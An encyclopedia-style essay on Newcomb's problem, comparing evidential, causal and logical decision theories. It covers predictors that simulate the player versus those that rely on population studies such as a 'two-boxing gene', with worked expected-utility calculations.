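# Prediction by Simulation and Prediction by Population Study in Newcomb Problems

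## Newcomb's problem, the two-boxing gene and the rival decision theories

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose between acts. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Someone who is very good at predicting people's choices has set out money for you, and the amount depends on which choice they predicted you would make. It seems wise to make the choice that goes with the large sum, but it also seems wise to make the incompatible choice of taking everything within reach, since the amount is already fixed.

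The forecaster could predict your choice in at least two ways. It could run a copy or a detailed model of you on the same problem and see what it chooses, which is prediction by simulation. Or it could record what other people chose, note which traits went with each choice, and predict that you will choose as people with your traits did, which is prediction by population study. The two can look the same to you, with the same boxes, money and record of success. Philosophers disagree about whether you should make the same choice in both cases. The disagreement also matters outside the puzzle, because some medical decisions have the same structure as the population case but involve no forecaster.

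### The boxes and the predictor

You stand in front of two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Before you arrived, a predictor, whom many authors call Omega, forecast your choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to one-box and left that box empty if it expected you to two-box. Nothing you do now can change the contents, and you know all of this when you choose.

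| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, Gardner (1974) gave Nozick a column of *Scientific American* to set out the two arguments. According to the expected-utility argument, the predictor's record means it has almost certainly foreseen your choice, so you will almost certainly get $1,000 if you take both boxes and $1 million if you take only the opaque one. You should therefore one-box. According to the dominance argument, you should two-box because taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more whether or not the opaque box contains the million. Of the first 148 readers who wrote in, 89 would one-box and 37 would two-box. The other 22 proposed some way of cheating or thought that the set-up, or the predictor, could not exist.

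Many of the one-boxers thought two-boxing was an attempt to outwit the predictor, a view Nozick considered too simple. A convinced two-boxer expects the opaque box to be empty and expects to go home with $1,000. He still thinks taking both boxes is right, because leaving the $1,000 behind would not have put anything in the other box.

In his 1969 text, Nozick does not specify the predictor's method. He asks the reader to have "enormous confidence" in the forecast but gives no figure, as Schmidtz and Wright (2008) note in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*; they assume 90 percent accuracy for their calculations. In the 1974 column, Nozick suggested that the predictor might be God, or a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of your brain. Even the brain measurement does not settle the method, since the student could feed it into a working model of you or look up what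 earlier subjects with similar brains did. The argument for one-boxing rests on the predictor's record, and the argument for two-boxing rests on the fact that the contents of the boxes no longer change. Neither depends on how the prediction is made, which may be why the method drew so little attention for so long.

### A predictor that reads your genes

*Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems* (Oesterheld 2015), a LessWrong post, describes a version of the problem in which the prediction rests on a population study. The study shows that most people who two-box in Newcomb problems have a certain gene, and that people who one-box do not have it. The predictor has not simulated you but has only looked at your DNA. It has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if you lack this "two-boxing gene" and left the box empty if you carry it. The transparent box holds $1,000 as before.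 The problem has a point only if you do not know whether you carry the gene, since otherwise you would know what is in the opaque box and could simply take both.

A causal graph has a node for each fact and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. In the graph of the two-boxing gene problem, one arrow runs from the gene to your choice, because the gene somehow leads its carriers to two-box. Another runs from the gene to the predictor, and a third from the predictor to the contents of the opaque box. Your choice and the contents together determine your payoff. No arrow runs from your choice to the contents or back to the gene. Oesterheld then removed the predictor from the graph, on the ground that it does little more than translate genes into money, and drew an arrow directly from the gene to the opaque box.

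Without the predictor, the drawing has the same structure as a medical Newcomb problem, in which a hidden condition causes both a harmless act and a disease, so the act is evidence of the disease without causing it. Nozick had used a case of this form against one-boxing. A man knows that his father was one of two men, S or T. S died in his thirties of a painful inherited disease, and T did not carry the gene for it. Anyone who inherits the gene also inherits a tendency toward the scholarly life. The man slightly prefers an academic career to professional baseball, but he chooses baseball because he reasons that becoming an academic would indicate that S was probably his father and that he will probably die young. Nozick called this "perfectly wild". The man's choice of career is evidence about who his father was, but it has no influence on who his father was.

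In making this comparison, Nozick cautioned that a similar case with a clear answer is not enough to settle a hard one, because whatever makes the case hard may also be a reason to decide it differently. Anyone who draws the parallel must explain why the hard case is less clear, and the explanation must not include a reason to decide it differently. The caution applies equally to reasoning in the other direction, from the ordinary Newcomb problem to the gene case.

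Oesterheld compared his problem to the chewing gum problem from Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). In that problem, a gene called CGTA gives its carriers throat abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum. Chewing gum does not cause abscesses and has a small benefit of its own. A study has found that people who chew gum get abscesses more often, and you are deciding whether to chew. CGTA corresponds to the two-boxing gene, chewing gum to taking the extra $1,000, and the abscess to finding the opaque box empty. Yet Oesterheld presumed that most readers of the forum would one-box in his problem, while the usual verdict on the medical cases is that you should chew. The only difference he could find between the two stories was some intuition that the medical one leaves unstated.

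### Evidential and causal decision theory

Decision theories turn intuitions of this sort into rules. The ones at issue here all tell an agent to maximise expected utility, where utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome (dollars will do for it here). Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the common core roughly like this, with *a* for an act, *o* for an outcome and U for utility:

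EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o) · U(o)

The sum runs over all outcomes, and P(a ↪ o) is the probability of outcome *o* in the hypothetical scenario where the agent does *a*. The theories differ in how they build that scenario.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) builds it by conditioning. The agent supposes that she has learned that she did *a*, and revises all her beliefs accordingly, including her beliefs about the past:

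EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

Causal decision theory (CDT) builds it by intervention. The agent imagines setting the act by hand, lets everything downstream of the act in the causal graph change with it, and holds the rest fixed. The usual notation for this is the *do* operator of the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) · U(o)

Yudkowsky and Soares show the difference with two banknotes. A sensible agent can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If you learn that she picked up the $1, you should suspect that she had a good reason, perhaps that someone nearby is paying $1,000 for $1 bills. If you instead imagine that she had taken the $1 rather than the $100, you should conclude that she would be $99 poorer.

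Take the standard problem with a predictor that is right 90 percent of the time. For EDT, one-boxing makes it 90 percent likely that the opaque box is full, and two-boxing makes it 90 percent likely that it is empty:

One-box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

Two-box: 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000

So the evidential agent one-boxes. The predictor need not be anywhere near this good. Many of Gardner's correspondents worked out that one-boxing comes out ahead as soon as the accuracy passes 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin. (The formula does need both acts to have some probability above zero, because the agent cannot condition on an act that she is certain not to perform.)

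For CDT, let *p* be the probability that the opaque box is full. The act has no influence on the contents, so *p* is the same in both lines:

One-box: p × $1,000,000

Two-box: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever *p* is, and the calculation doesn't use the 90 percent figure. This is the dominance argument written as an equation.

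The same causal calculation applies to the two-boxing gene. In Yudkowsky and Soares's graph of the ordinary problem, the agent's predisposition causes both her act and the prediction. Replacing "predisposition" with "gene" gives Oesterheld's graph. A causal agent therefore has no reason to treat the two problems differently, and takes both boxes in each.

EDT's verdict depends more on the study. Suppose you adopt its frequencies as your own probabilities, and that "most" two-boxers means 90 percent of them. No one-boxer in the study had the gene, so one-boxing is worth the full $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth $101,000, as before, so you should one-box. But adopting the frequencies is open to doubt. William Bamberger, an economist who wrote to Gardner, objected that one-boxers compare the average payoffs of people who take one box and people who take two, when they should compare what a given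 individual would get from each choice. Nozick replied that the problem lies in how to compute the probability for a given individual. Bamberger's objection can seem minor when the predictor has a long, nearly perfect record and has been right about you in particular, but it seems much stronger when the only evidence about you is a table of what other people did.

### Theories that choose the output of a procedure

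From 2009 on, a third family of theories, called logical decision theories, grew out of discussions on LessWrong and work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They share the idea that an agent's decision determines the output of a decision procedure, and that the same procedure may run in more than one place.

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, argued for the idea with two pocket calculators, both set to work out 123 × 456. You inspect every part of both before one goes to Mars and the other to Venus, but you don't do the calculation yourself. When the calculator on Venus shows 56,088, you learn what the one on Mars will show, although neither affects the other. An unnoticed common cause at the factory can't explain this, because your inspection was complete. Under the ordinary rules of causal graphs, once you know all the common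 causes of two events that don't affect each other, observing one should give you no further information about the other. Yudkowsky concluded that the graph lacks a node for the result of 123 × 456, with arrows to both screens. The two screens are then logically dependent, meaning that both depend on the output of the same procedure though neither causes the other.

His timeless decision theory (TDT) gives the agent's own decision a node of this kind. The agent intervenes on that node and leaves the physical act to follow from it:

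EU(a) = Σ P(this computation yields a □→ o | rest of the universe) · U(o)

The symbol □→ is read as "if it were so, then". Everything downstream of the computation's output varies with *a*, including past events. The agent takes everything upstream of the output as given and draws no new conclusions about it.

Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, reached a neighbouring theory, updateless decision theory (UDT), by asking how one should design a computer program that makes decisions. Call the program S, its memories and sensory data X, and its output Y. If S returns Y on input X, then every program anywhere that calls S with that input receives Y. So does every program that calls a different but logically equivalent routine. The physical universe can count as one such program, with S embedded in it. The agent picks the Y that maximises

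Σ P_Y(E) · U(E)

where E is a complete history of how all the programs she cares about run, and P_Y is her probability distribution over those histories on the supposition that S returns Y. She does no explicit updating on what she observes. The observations come in only as the input X.

Functional decision theory (FDT), the most recent of the three, has a formula that differs from the causal one in what stands inside the *do*:

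EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)) · U(o)

Here P is the agent's probability distribution, *x* is what she has observed, and G is a graph of causal and logical dependences. The causal agent directly sets her physical act, whereas the functional agent sets the output of the function she is computing, on exactly these inputs. Yudkowsky and Soares use the term "subjunctive dependence" for what other authors call logical dependence.

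An agent of this family one-boxes when the predictor simulates her because her decision procedure runs twice on the same problem, first in the simulation and then in the room with the boxes. She reasons that if the procedure outputs "one-box", the simulation did too, so the predictor filled the opaque box and she collects $1,000,000. If it outputs "two-box", the simulation did too, and the opaque box is empty, so she collects $1,000. The simulation cannot one-box if she then takes both boxes, just as two working calculators cannot give different answers to the same sum. An imperfect simulation weakens the link between her choice and the prediction but does not remove it. With a predictor that is right 99 percent of the time, Yudkowsky and Soares calculate an expected payoff of $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

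An evidential agent would reach the same figures by different reasoning. She considers what her act is evidence for, while a functional agent considers what else depends on the output of her decision procedure and ignores correlations that come from anything else. So, for Yudkowsky and Soares, the functional agent one-boxes against a predictor but still smokes in the smoking lesion problem, a medical Newcomb problem with a lesion in place of the gene. They class the link between the lesion's effects and her act as merely statistical. She can't use the formula to sort correlations in this way, because she needs the graph G before she can apply it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody has yet worked out how to infer logical dependencies from observation and experiment, as Pearl did for causal ones, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

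Oesterheld's predictor relies on a gene and a study, and contains no model of the agent. He assumed that an agent who follows timeless decision theory (TDT) would two-box, as a causal decision theorist would, because nothing in the problem simulates her. A commenter on his post replied that the study serves the purpose a simulation normally would. Oesterheld answered that he had briefly considered whether a TDT agent would treat the study as a simulation, but had dropped the idea. An agent who follows a logical decision theory should take one box if the participants' choices count as earlier runs of her own decision procedure, and both boxes if the gene is just another fact about her that the procedure's output doesn't change.

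## How to tell a simulation from a study-based prediction

Whether the participants' choices can count as runs of your own procedure depends partly on how the predictor made its forecast, which stories about Newcomb's problem seldom specify. If the predictor ran a copy of you, it predicted by simulation. If it checked you for a marker or looked up how often people like you take one box, it relied on a population study. If it read your program or your brain and worked out what you would choose, the method could be either, depending on how much of the program or brain it read.

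### Four ways to make the forecast

*Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a LessWrong post by a mathematics student, and the discussion below it describe the order of events when the predictor runs a copy of the player. The predictor scans a player, A, and starts a simulation of her, B, in a sham version of the game, where it tells B that it has already made its prediction. After B chooses, the predictor fills A's opaque box or leaves it empty to match B's choice. A faces the boxes only after this. Only B's choice affects what is in the box, so no backward causation is needed.

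This forecast uses everything the scan recorded, including A's memories and the arguments she finds convincing. If a change in A's reasoning would have changed her choice, the same change in B would have changed the forecast. The exception is anything that happens to A alone after the scan, such as a conversation on the way to the boxes. B must also be unable to tell that it is the simulation. If B saw a sign identifying it as the simulation, it could one-box, and A, seeing no sign, could take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000.

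A predictor may not need to run a program to predict its choice. One commenter on Oesterheld's post imagined a game for deterministic computer programs that cannot look at their own code. The predictor reads each program's code, works out whether the program will one-box in this very game, and fills the box if it will. A complete analysis uses every part of the code that bears on that choice, so it is as sensitive to the program's reasoning as running a copy would be.

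A complete analysis isn't always possible. Another commenter described a program that works out what the predictor expects and does the opposite, so any forecast about it will be wrong. The difficulty is general, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish running. A working predictor would probably use shortcuts, perhaps a quick test that gets 99 percent of programs right. A program that reasons in an unusual way could be among the 1 percent it gets wrong.

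Checking for a marker takes much less work. One commenter imagined that every AI has a constant in its code called TMP3, and that AIs tend to one-box if it is true and two-box if it is false. The predictor looks only at TMP3, which an AI can't change by reasoning differently. An AI could therefore read its own code, find that TMP3 is true, take both boxes and collect $1,001,000. This would not work against a predictor that had analysed the whole program, because the analysis would have covered what the AI does after reading its code. The commenter concluded that an AI should two-box in the TMP3 game, but wasn't sure that the game still counted as a Newcomb problem.

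A human version uses the photic sneeze reflex, which makes some people sneeze in bright light. The predictor gives you $1,000,000 if you have the gene for the reflex and, separately, $1,000 if you can look into a bright lamp without sneezing. People who sneeze will be richer on average than people who don't, but you should still hold the sneeze back if you can, because doing so doesn't affect whether you get the million.

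Whether the two-boxing gene resembles TMP3 depends on what the gene does. The predictor might know only that a textbook links a certain stretch of DNA to two-boxing. Or the gene might produce a brain that follows a particular chain of reasoning, and the predictor might have worked through that reasoning and found that it leads to two-boxing. The predictor would then be analysing the player's reasoning, even though it measured only DNA. Oesterheld's problem specifies only the statistical link, so either case is possible.

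To use a frequency, the predictor only has to find out which group you belong to. Suppose it knows that 90 percent of accountants one-box, so it fills the opaque box for every accountant. It is right 90 percent of the time, but it is wrong about every accountant who two-boxes, and each of them gets $1,001,000. So an overall accuracy of 90 percent does not guarantee a 90 percent chance of finding the box full if you one-box and empty if you two-box. You could change the forecast only by leaving the group, here by giving up accountancy, before the predictor looked. If you know your group and the predictor's rule, even EDT tells you to take both boxes, because the opaque box is certainly full either way.

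### Choosing by the letters in a name

In *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described a way of choosing that a predictor could hardly foresee by a shortcut. A player facing the boxes starts thinking about a counsellor at his old summer camp. He counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" and "candy bar", gets 27, and takes one box because the number is odd. To foresee this, the predictor must know about the camp, the counsellor and the candy bars under the bed, and that the player would think of them just then. Aaronson called the task "you-complete", meaning that anyone who can predict this choice can predict everything else about you. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) repeats the argument with the name of a childhood friend, and concludes that a reliable predictor must have a simulation of you detailed enough to be another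 copy of you.

Whether or not that conclusion follows, the example is a good test of a predictor's method. A simulated player remembers the same camp, counts the same 27 letters and takes one box, but a gene test reveals nothing about the number of letters in a counsellor's name. Suppose 1,000 people choose by counting letters, and half of them arrive at an odd number. A predictor that goes by the two-boxing gene will do no better than chance, predicting roughly 500 choices correctly however many of the people have the gene.

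You could also imagine running the test before any real money is at stake. The predictor lets you play as many practice rounds as you like with play money, and you do your best to surprise it. You count letters, follow absurdly long arguments, or reach for one box and grab the second at the last moment. If the predictor is simulating you well, the opaque box is full whenever you one-box and empty whenever you two-box. If it is checking your genes, the contents are the same in every round, since your genes are the same in every round. (You would then know after one round what the real box will hold, and could take both boxes without a qualm.)

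Tossing an actual coin is different from counting letters, because a perfect copy of you does not make the coin fall the same way. Aaronson showed that this doesn't help you. Say you one-box with probability *p*, and the predictor, knowing this, fills the opaque box with the same probability. Your expected payoff is

1,000,000p² + 1,001,000p(1 − p) + 1,000(1 − p)² = 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p)

which is highest when *p* is 1. The predictor will sometimes be wrong about you, but you still do best by being certain to one-box.

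Readers of Aaronson's blog doubted that the predictor needed a copy of your whole brain. A commenter, Wolfgang, objected that the predictor only has to forecast which box you pick, and that this might involve only a small part of your brain. Aaronson answered that you could base the choice on any memory or feeling, so the predictor must account for all of them. Another reader thought it unreasonable to assume that people can base a decision on any part of their experience, given their limited computing power. Wolfgang also imagined Aaronson's solution becoming famous. The predictor would then only have to check whether you knew and accepted it. Since nearly everybody would accept it, the predictor would expect one-boxing, and you could safely take both boxes.

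*Simulation-aware causal decision theory* defends the stronger claim that a reliable predictor is almost certainly a simulator. Its argument is that if the predictor couldn't follow some process in your head, you could defeat the forecast by letting that process make your choice. This is a fair point about a predictor that stays accurate when people try to defeat it, but it is much weaker for one whose record comes from people who didn't try. Most people facing the boxes would think about the money, and a predictor might forecast their choices well enough with a shortcut instead of a simulation.

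A predictor that fails on letter-counting is not running a good copy of you, but it may still correctly predict the choice you'd make for ordinary reasons with a million dollars at stake. For your decision, the correlation under the real incentives matters more than the one in the practice rounds. The practice rounds do explain why one-boxing against a simulation can seem so obvious. Whatever you choose, and for whatever reason, the contents of the box match your choice. If the correlation holds only for people who choose in certain ways, the case for one-boxing is weaker and depends on whether you are one of those people.

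### Accuracy for you and accuracy on average

A predictor that has been right 90 percent of the time might have a 90 percent chance of being right about each player, or it might be almost always right about some kinds of player and no more accurate than a coin toss about others.

The statistician Radford Neal (2006) gave examples of two kinds of prediction error in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. In the first, the predictor runs a highly accurate simulation, but a careless assistant sometimes fills the boxes incorrectly. These mistakes don't depend on who is playing, so if the assistant makes one in every ten games, the forecast is 90 percent accurate for each player, and no player has reason to think that she in particular can beat it. In the second, the simulation itself goes wrong, for example whenever a player thinks of one particular argument.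 A player who thinks of that argument does have reason to think she can beat the forecast, and Neal held that errors of this sort undermine the whole scenario.

A population study can easily have errors of this second sort. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 players choose on impulse and 200 deliberate, and that a gene determines what a player chooses on impulse but doesn't affect the outcome of deliberation.

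| Players | Number | Correct forecasts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose on impulse | 800 | 800 | 100% |
| Deliberate | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

Anyone working through an expected-utility calculation is deliberating. If the predictor is right about half of the deliberators who one-box and half of those who two-box, an evidential agent among them should calculate as follows:

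One-box: 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500,000

Two-box: 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000

She should take both boxes. If she had used the overall figure of 90 percent, she would have taken only one and given up $1,000 for no reason. But Gardner's correspondents found that accuracy barely better than chance is enough to favour one-boxing, so even a very slight ability to predict how deliberations end would reverse this recommendation.

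The predictor's overall error rate limits how many players can be right in thinking their own reasoning is too subtle for it. If the predictor does no better than a coin toss on these players, it is wrong about half of them, so their share of all players can be at most twice the overall error rate. That is 20 percent when the error rate is 10 percent, and 0.2 percent, or two players in every 1,000, when it is 0.1 percent. If more than two in 1,000 deliberated in the second case, the predictor must have been better than a coin toss at foreseeing what some of them would do.

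In the comments on Oesterheld's post, one reader expected people who think as he does to be exceptions to the correlation with the gene. Oesterheld asked whether he would still count himself an exception if 99.9 percent of two-boxers had the gene. The reader replied that he had been assuming around 70 percent, and that 99.9 percent would be strong evidence against some of his beliefs about how genes affect decisions. His response seems right, because everybody who deliberates could be an exception at 70 percent, but hardly anyone could be at 99.9 percent unless the study included few deliberators.

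The predictor's choice of players also matters. A predictor that merely judges character could keep a perfect record by inviting only people it felt very sure about. An invitation would then be evidence that you are predictable, even if the predictor would do badly with the general public. The relevant record covers people who were selected as you were and who reasoned roughly as you are reasoning, with separate figures for one-boxers and two-boxers.

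### You may be the simulation

CDT recommends taking both boxes because your choice cannot affect the contents. But if the predictor works by simulation, the simulated player's choice did affect the contents, and you may be that player. As Aaronson pointed out, you can't find out by pinching yourself, because the simulated you would do the same and feel the same thing.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, give the argument in its shortest form. Suppose you think it equally likely that you are the real player and that you are the simulation, and that in either case you want the real player to get as much money as possible. If you are the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the box. If you are real, it costs $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better by

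0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

and CDT recommends it without any appeal to evidence about the past.

The payoffs depend on what you expect the other version of you to do. Suppose you are 99 percent confident that each version one-boxes. If you are the simulation and you one-box, the real player finds a full box. She takes it alone with probability 0.99 and takes both boxes with probability 0.01, for an average of $1,000,010. If you are the simulation and you two-box, she finds an empty box and has a 0.01 probability of taking both boxes and getting $1,000, for an average of $10. If you are real, the box is full with probability 0.99, so one-boxing is worth $990,000 on average and two-boxing $991,000.

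| | One-box | Two-box |
|---|---|---|
| You are the simulation | $1,000,010 | $10 |
| You are real | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Average of the two | $995,005 | $495,505 |

The gap in the last row is again $499,500, and it would be the same if you replaced 99 percent with any other figure. An agent therefore does better to one-box whether she starts out expecting to one-box or to two-box. You don't need to think the two possibilities equally likely, because one-boxing is better whenever the probability that you are the simulation exceeds 1 in 1,001.

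Nozick supported two-boxing by imagining a friend who can see into both boxes and would tell you to take both. Neal replied that if you are in the simulation, your friend may not be there. If he is there and understands the situation, he will tell you to take only the opaque box.

The argument also works for a less accurate predictor. Cooper and colleagues describe one that first tosses a coin. On heads it decides at random whether to fill the opaque box, and on tails it simulates you and acts on the result, so it is right 75 percent of the time. You exist once if the coin lands heads and twice if tails. Philosophers disagree about how to assign probabilities in such cases. On one view, heads and tails are still equally likely when you find yourself at the boxes, so the probability that you are the simulation is one quarter. On another, you should give equal weight to the three situations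 you might be in, so the probability is one third. Both figures are far above the threshold of 1 in 1,001, so CDT recommends one-boxing on either view.

Everything so far assumes that the simulated player cares about the real one. Suppose instead that each version of you cares only about itself, and that you are 99 percent confident that both versions two-box. If you are the simulation, you gain nothing from either choice, because the predictor will switch you off as soon as you have chosen. If you are real, one-boxing is worth $10,000 (a 1 percent chance of $1,000,000) and two-boxing is worth $11,000. Weighting the two possibilities equally gives $5,000 for one-boxing and $5,500 for two-boxing, so two-boxing is now the better choice under CDT. Again, this result does not depend on the 99 percent figure.

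Defenders of the argument have mostly assumed the shared concern. Aaronson told a reader that even if you are in a simulated world, your goal is by assumption to maximise the earnings of the "you" in the real one. Neal supposed either that the simulated you has sympathy for the real you or that you already meant to give the money to charity, so it doesn't matter which of you earns it. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* concedes that the theory may fail at this assumption, but adds that anyone designing an agent would at least want to give it this concern. These replies show that a CDT agent with suitable desires one-boxes, but they don't help an ordinary selfish person who thinks she should end up with the million.

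Selfishness causes the same problem in cases without a predictor. Suppose two perfect copies of a computer program are in separate rooms. Each can send the other $1,000,000 or keep $1,000 for itself, and each wants money only for itself. They will do the same thing, so both will end up with $1,000,000 or both with $1,000. A CDT agent keeps the $1,000. She may not know which copy she is, but either way her choice doesn't affect whether the other copy sends her the money. If keeping the $1,000 is a mistake, uncertainty about which copy she is doesn't explain why. Sending the money would seem just as sensible if the copies could tell which one they were, for example because one had a red hat and the other a blue one, as long as the hats didn't affect their choices.

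Uncertainty about being a simulation also may not be what persuades one-boxers. After a hundred practice rounds, you would expect $1,000,000 from one-boxing and $1,000 from two-boxing, perhaps without ever having wondered whether you were real.

Perhaps the most serious objection is that a predictor could be accurate without simulating anyone. It might use your genes, or observe many people very similar to you. Neal thought the only plausible way to predict such choices very accurately is to measure the brain in detail and simulate it, and that anyone who disagrees should at least hint at how else it could be done. This is persuasive for a predictor that is almost never wrong, but it doesn't apply to one that is right 70 or 90 percent of the time, as one might expect from a study.

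Cooper and colleagues suggest that literal simulation may not be necessary. They argue that whether you should think you might be some entity could depend only on how that entity behaves, and that if a prediction is bound to match your act, perhaps you should treat it as an exact copy of yourself. They prove that beliefs of roughly this kind exist for many problems in which somebody else's behaviour varies smoothly with yours. With those beliefs, CDT permits the policy you would have been happiest to learn in advance that you would follow, though it may also permit worse ones.

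In one of their examples, Dorothea and her twin Theodora must each choose whether to cooperate with the other. Theodora behaves as if she ran three simulations of Dorothea and, five times in six, did what the majority of them did. Because Theodora has to choose on two occasions, there are six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea thinks she is six times as likely to be simulated as real. The example matters for studies because a simulated Dorothea affects Theodora's choice only when the other two in her group of three disagree. If Dorothea is sure that the other two will both cooperate, her choice as a simulation changes nothing, so under CDT she should defect in case she is the real one.

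### When you might be a subject in the study

In the usual story of the two-boxing gene, the study is over and you took no part in it, so you have no reason to think that your choice is one of the choices the predictor relied on, and CDT recommends taking both boxes. Cooper and colleagues agree about a predictor that reads your DNA at birth, leaving aside uncertainty about who you are. At any time after your birth, CDT recommends committing to two-boxing. It would recommend committing to one-boxing only if you imagined yourself choosing your own genes before birth.

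Oesterheld mentioned, however, that the researchers might tell their subjects about an earlier study, so that each subject's situation matches yours. You might then be unable to tell whether you are a subject in the study or the player who comes after it. This is less outlandish than wondering whether you are a simulation, because you know who you are and are unsure only about when your turn comes. A commenter under *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* compared this to knowing that you descend from a famous person but not whether you are a grandchild or a great-grandchild. People often have to act without knowing whether somebody else has already decided, and CDT has no difficulty with this.

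The argument would be harder to extend to subjects whom you can tell apart from yourself. In its simplest version, you consider only the places in the world where someone would see exactly what you see. Cooper and colleagues note that differently coloured shoes on two twins would then be enough to stop CDT from reaching the best policy, and they allow an agent to think she might be someone with other observations. This may be tolerable with twins, but a study's subjects have different names, memories and lives, and you can hardly believe that you might be one of them when you know that you are not.

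So take the case where you are unsure only of your turn. There are 1,000 subjects, and the predictor will fill the later player's opaque box if at least 501 of them one-box. If you are a subject, your choice decides the matter only when exactly 500 of the other 999 one-box. Suppose each of the others is as likely to one-box as to two-box, independently of the rest. The probability that your choice is decisive is

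C(999, 500) / 2⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.025

where C(999, 500) is the number of ways to pick 500 people out of 999. One subject in this position decides the result about 2.5 percent of the time. If she cares only about the later player's winnings, one-boxing is worth about $25,000 to her. If you are the later player, one-boxing costs you $1,000. Even with equal chances of being in either position, one-boxing comes out about $12,000 ahead, so the argument does carry over to this study.

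The case for one-boxing carries over to a study only because the other participants are so evenly split. If each of them one-boxes with probability 0.6, the chance that your choice is decisive falls below one in a billion, and one-boxing is worth less than a cent to the later player. A single simulation, by contrast, always decides what goes in the box. People who reason alike may tend to choose alike, so that your choice goes with hundreds of others, but CDT doesn't count that as an effect of your choice. A logical decision theory may count it, depending on whether those people are running your procedure.

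The larger weakness is that the subjects are other people. The simulated player in Aaronson's story has no money of her own to win and, by assumption, wants what the real player wants. A subject who faces real boxes wants money for herself. Taking both boxes gets her an extra $1,000 for certain, with a 2.5 percent chance of costing a stranger $1,000,000. If you care only about yourself, you gain $1,000 by two-boxing whether you are a subject or the later player, so not knowing which you are gives you no reason to one-box. You would one-box for the later player's sake only if you valued a stranger getting a dollar more than getting about four cents yourself.

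## How to estimate what a study says about your own choice

A study can matter to an evidential agent even if she took no part in it and doesn't care about the people who did. EDT evaluates her options using the probability that the opaque box is full if she takes one box and the probability that it is full if she takes both. The participants' choices are her evidence about those two probabilities. But their frequencies describe a group, and she usually knows things about herself that weren't true of most of the group, including that she has heard of the study.

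### How strong the correlation has to be

Let *f₁* be the probability that the opaque box is full if you one-box, and *f₂* the probability that it is full if you two-box. For EDT the two choices are worth

One-box: f₁ × $1,000,000

Two-box: f₂ × $1,001,000 + (1 − f₂) × $1,000 = f₂ × $1,000,000 + $1,000

One-boxing is therefore better whenever

f₁ − f₂ > 0.001

A gap of more than a tenth of a percentage point is enough. If the predictor is right about one-boxers and two-boxers with the same probability *a*, the gap is 2a − 1, which passes 0.001 when *a* passes 0.5005, the accuracy that Gardner's correspondents worked out. The rule about the gap also applies to predictors that are better at spotting one kind of player than the other.

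The threshold equals the small sum divided by the large one, so it is this low only because the prize is so large. If the opaque box could hold no more than $10,000, the gap would have to exceed 0.1.

A hypothetical study of the two-boxing gene has 1,000 participants, 500 of whom carry the gene. Ninety percent of the carriers take both boxes, as do 10 percent of the non-carriers.

| | One-box | Two-box |
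|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 50 | 450 |
| Non-carriers | 450 | 50 |

The predictor fills the opaque box for anyone who lacks the gene. Of the 500 one-boxers, 450 lack it, so f₁ is 0.9. Of the 500 two-boxers, 50 lack it, so f₂ is 0.1. If you adopt these frequencies as your own probabilities, one-boxing has an expected value of $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. The difference between f₁ and f₂ is 0.8, which is 800 times the 0.001 threshold above which EDT recommends one-boxing.

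These figures come from reading down the columns, because EDT needs the share of two-boxers who carry the gene. The share of carriers who two-box is a different quantity, and the two agree here only because exactly half the participants are carriers. Suppose the gene has the same influence as before but is rare, with 10 carriers in every 1,000 people. Then 9 carriers and 99 non-carriers take both boxes, while 1 carrier and 891 non-carriers take one, so f₁ is about 0.999 and f₂ about 0.917. One-boxing still has the higher expected payoff, by about $81,000, but this gap is only a tenth of its former size. Researchers who study a rare gene often recruit as many carriers as non-carriers, because otherwise they would have very few carriers to study. A reader who copies probabilities from their table without correcting for this will greatly overestimate the correlation in her own population.

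### When few participants were in your position

Suppose that 900 of the participants chose without having heard of any link between genes and boxes, and the other 100 knew of an earlier study and thought hard about what to do. Of these 100, 50 carry the gene, and 26 of those carriers take both boxes. So do 24 of the 50 non-carriers.

| Participants | Carriers who two-box | Non-carriers who two-box | f₁ | f₂ | Gap |
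|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had not heard of a link | 424 of 450 | 26 of 450 | 0.942 | 0.058 | 0.884 |
| Knew and deliberated | 26 of 50 | 24 of 50 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| All | 450 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

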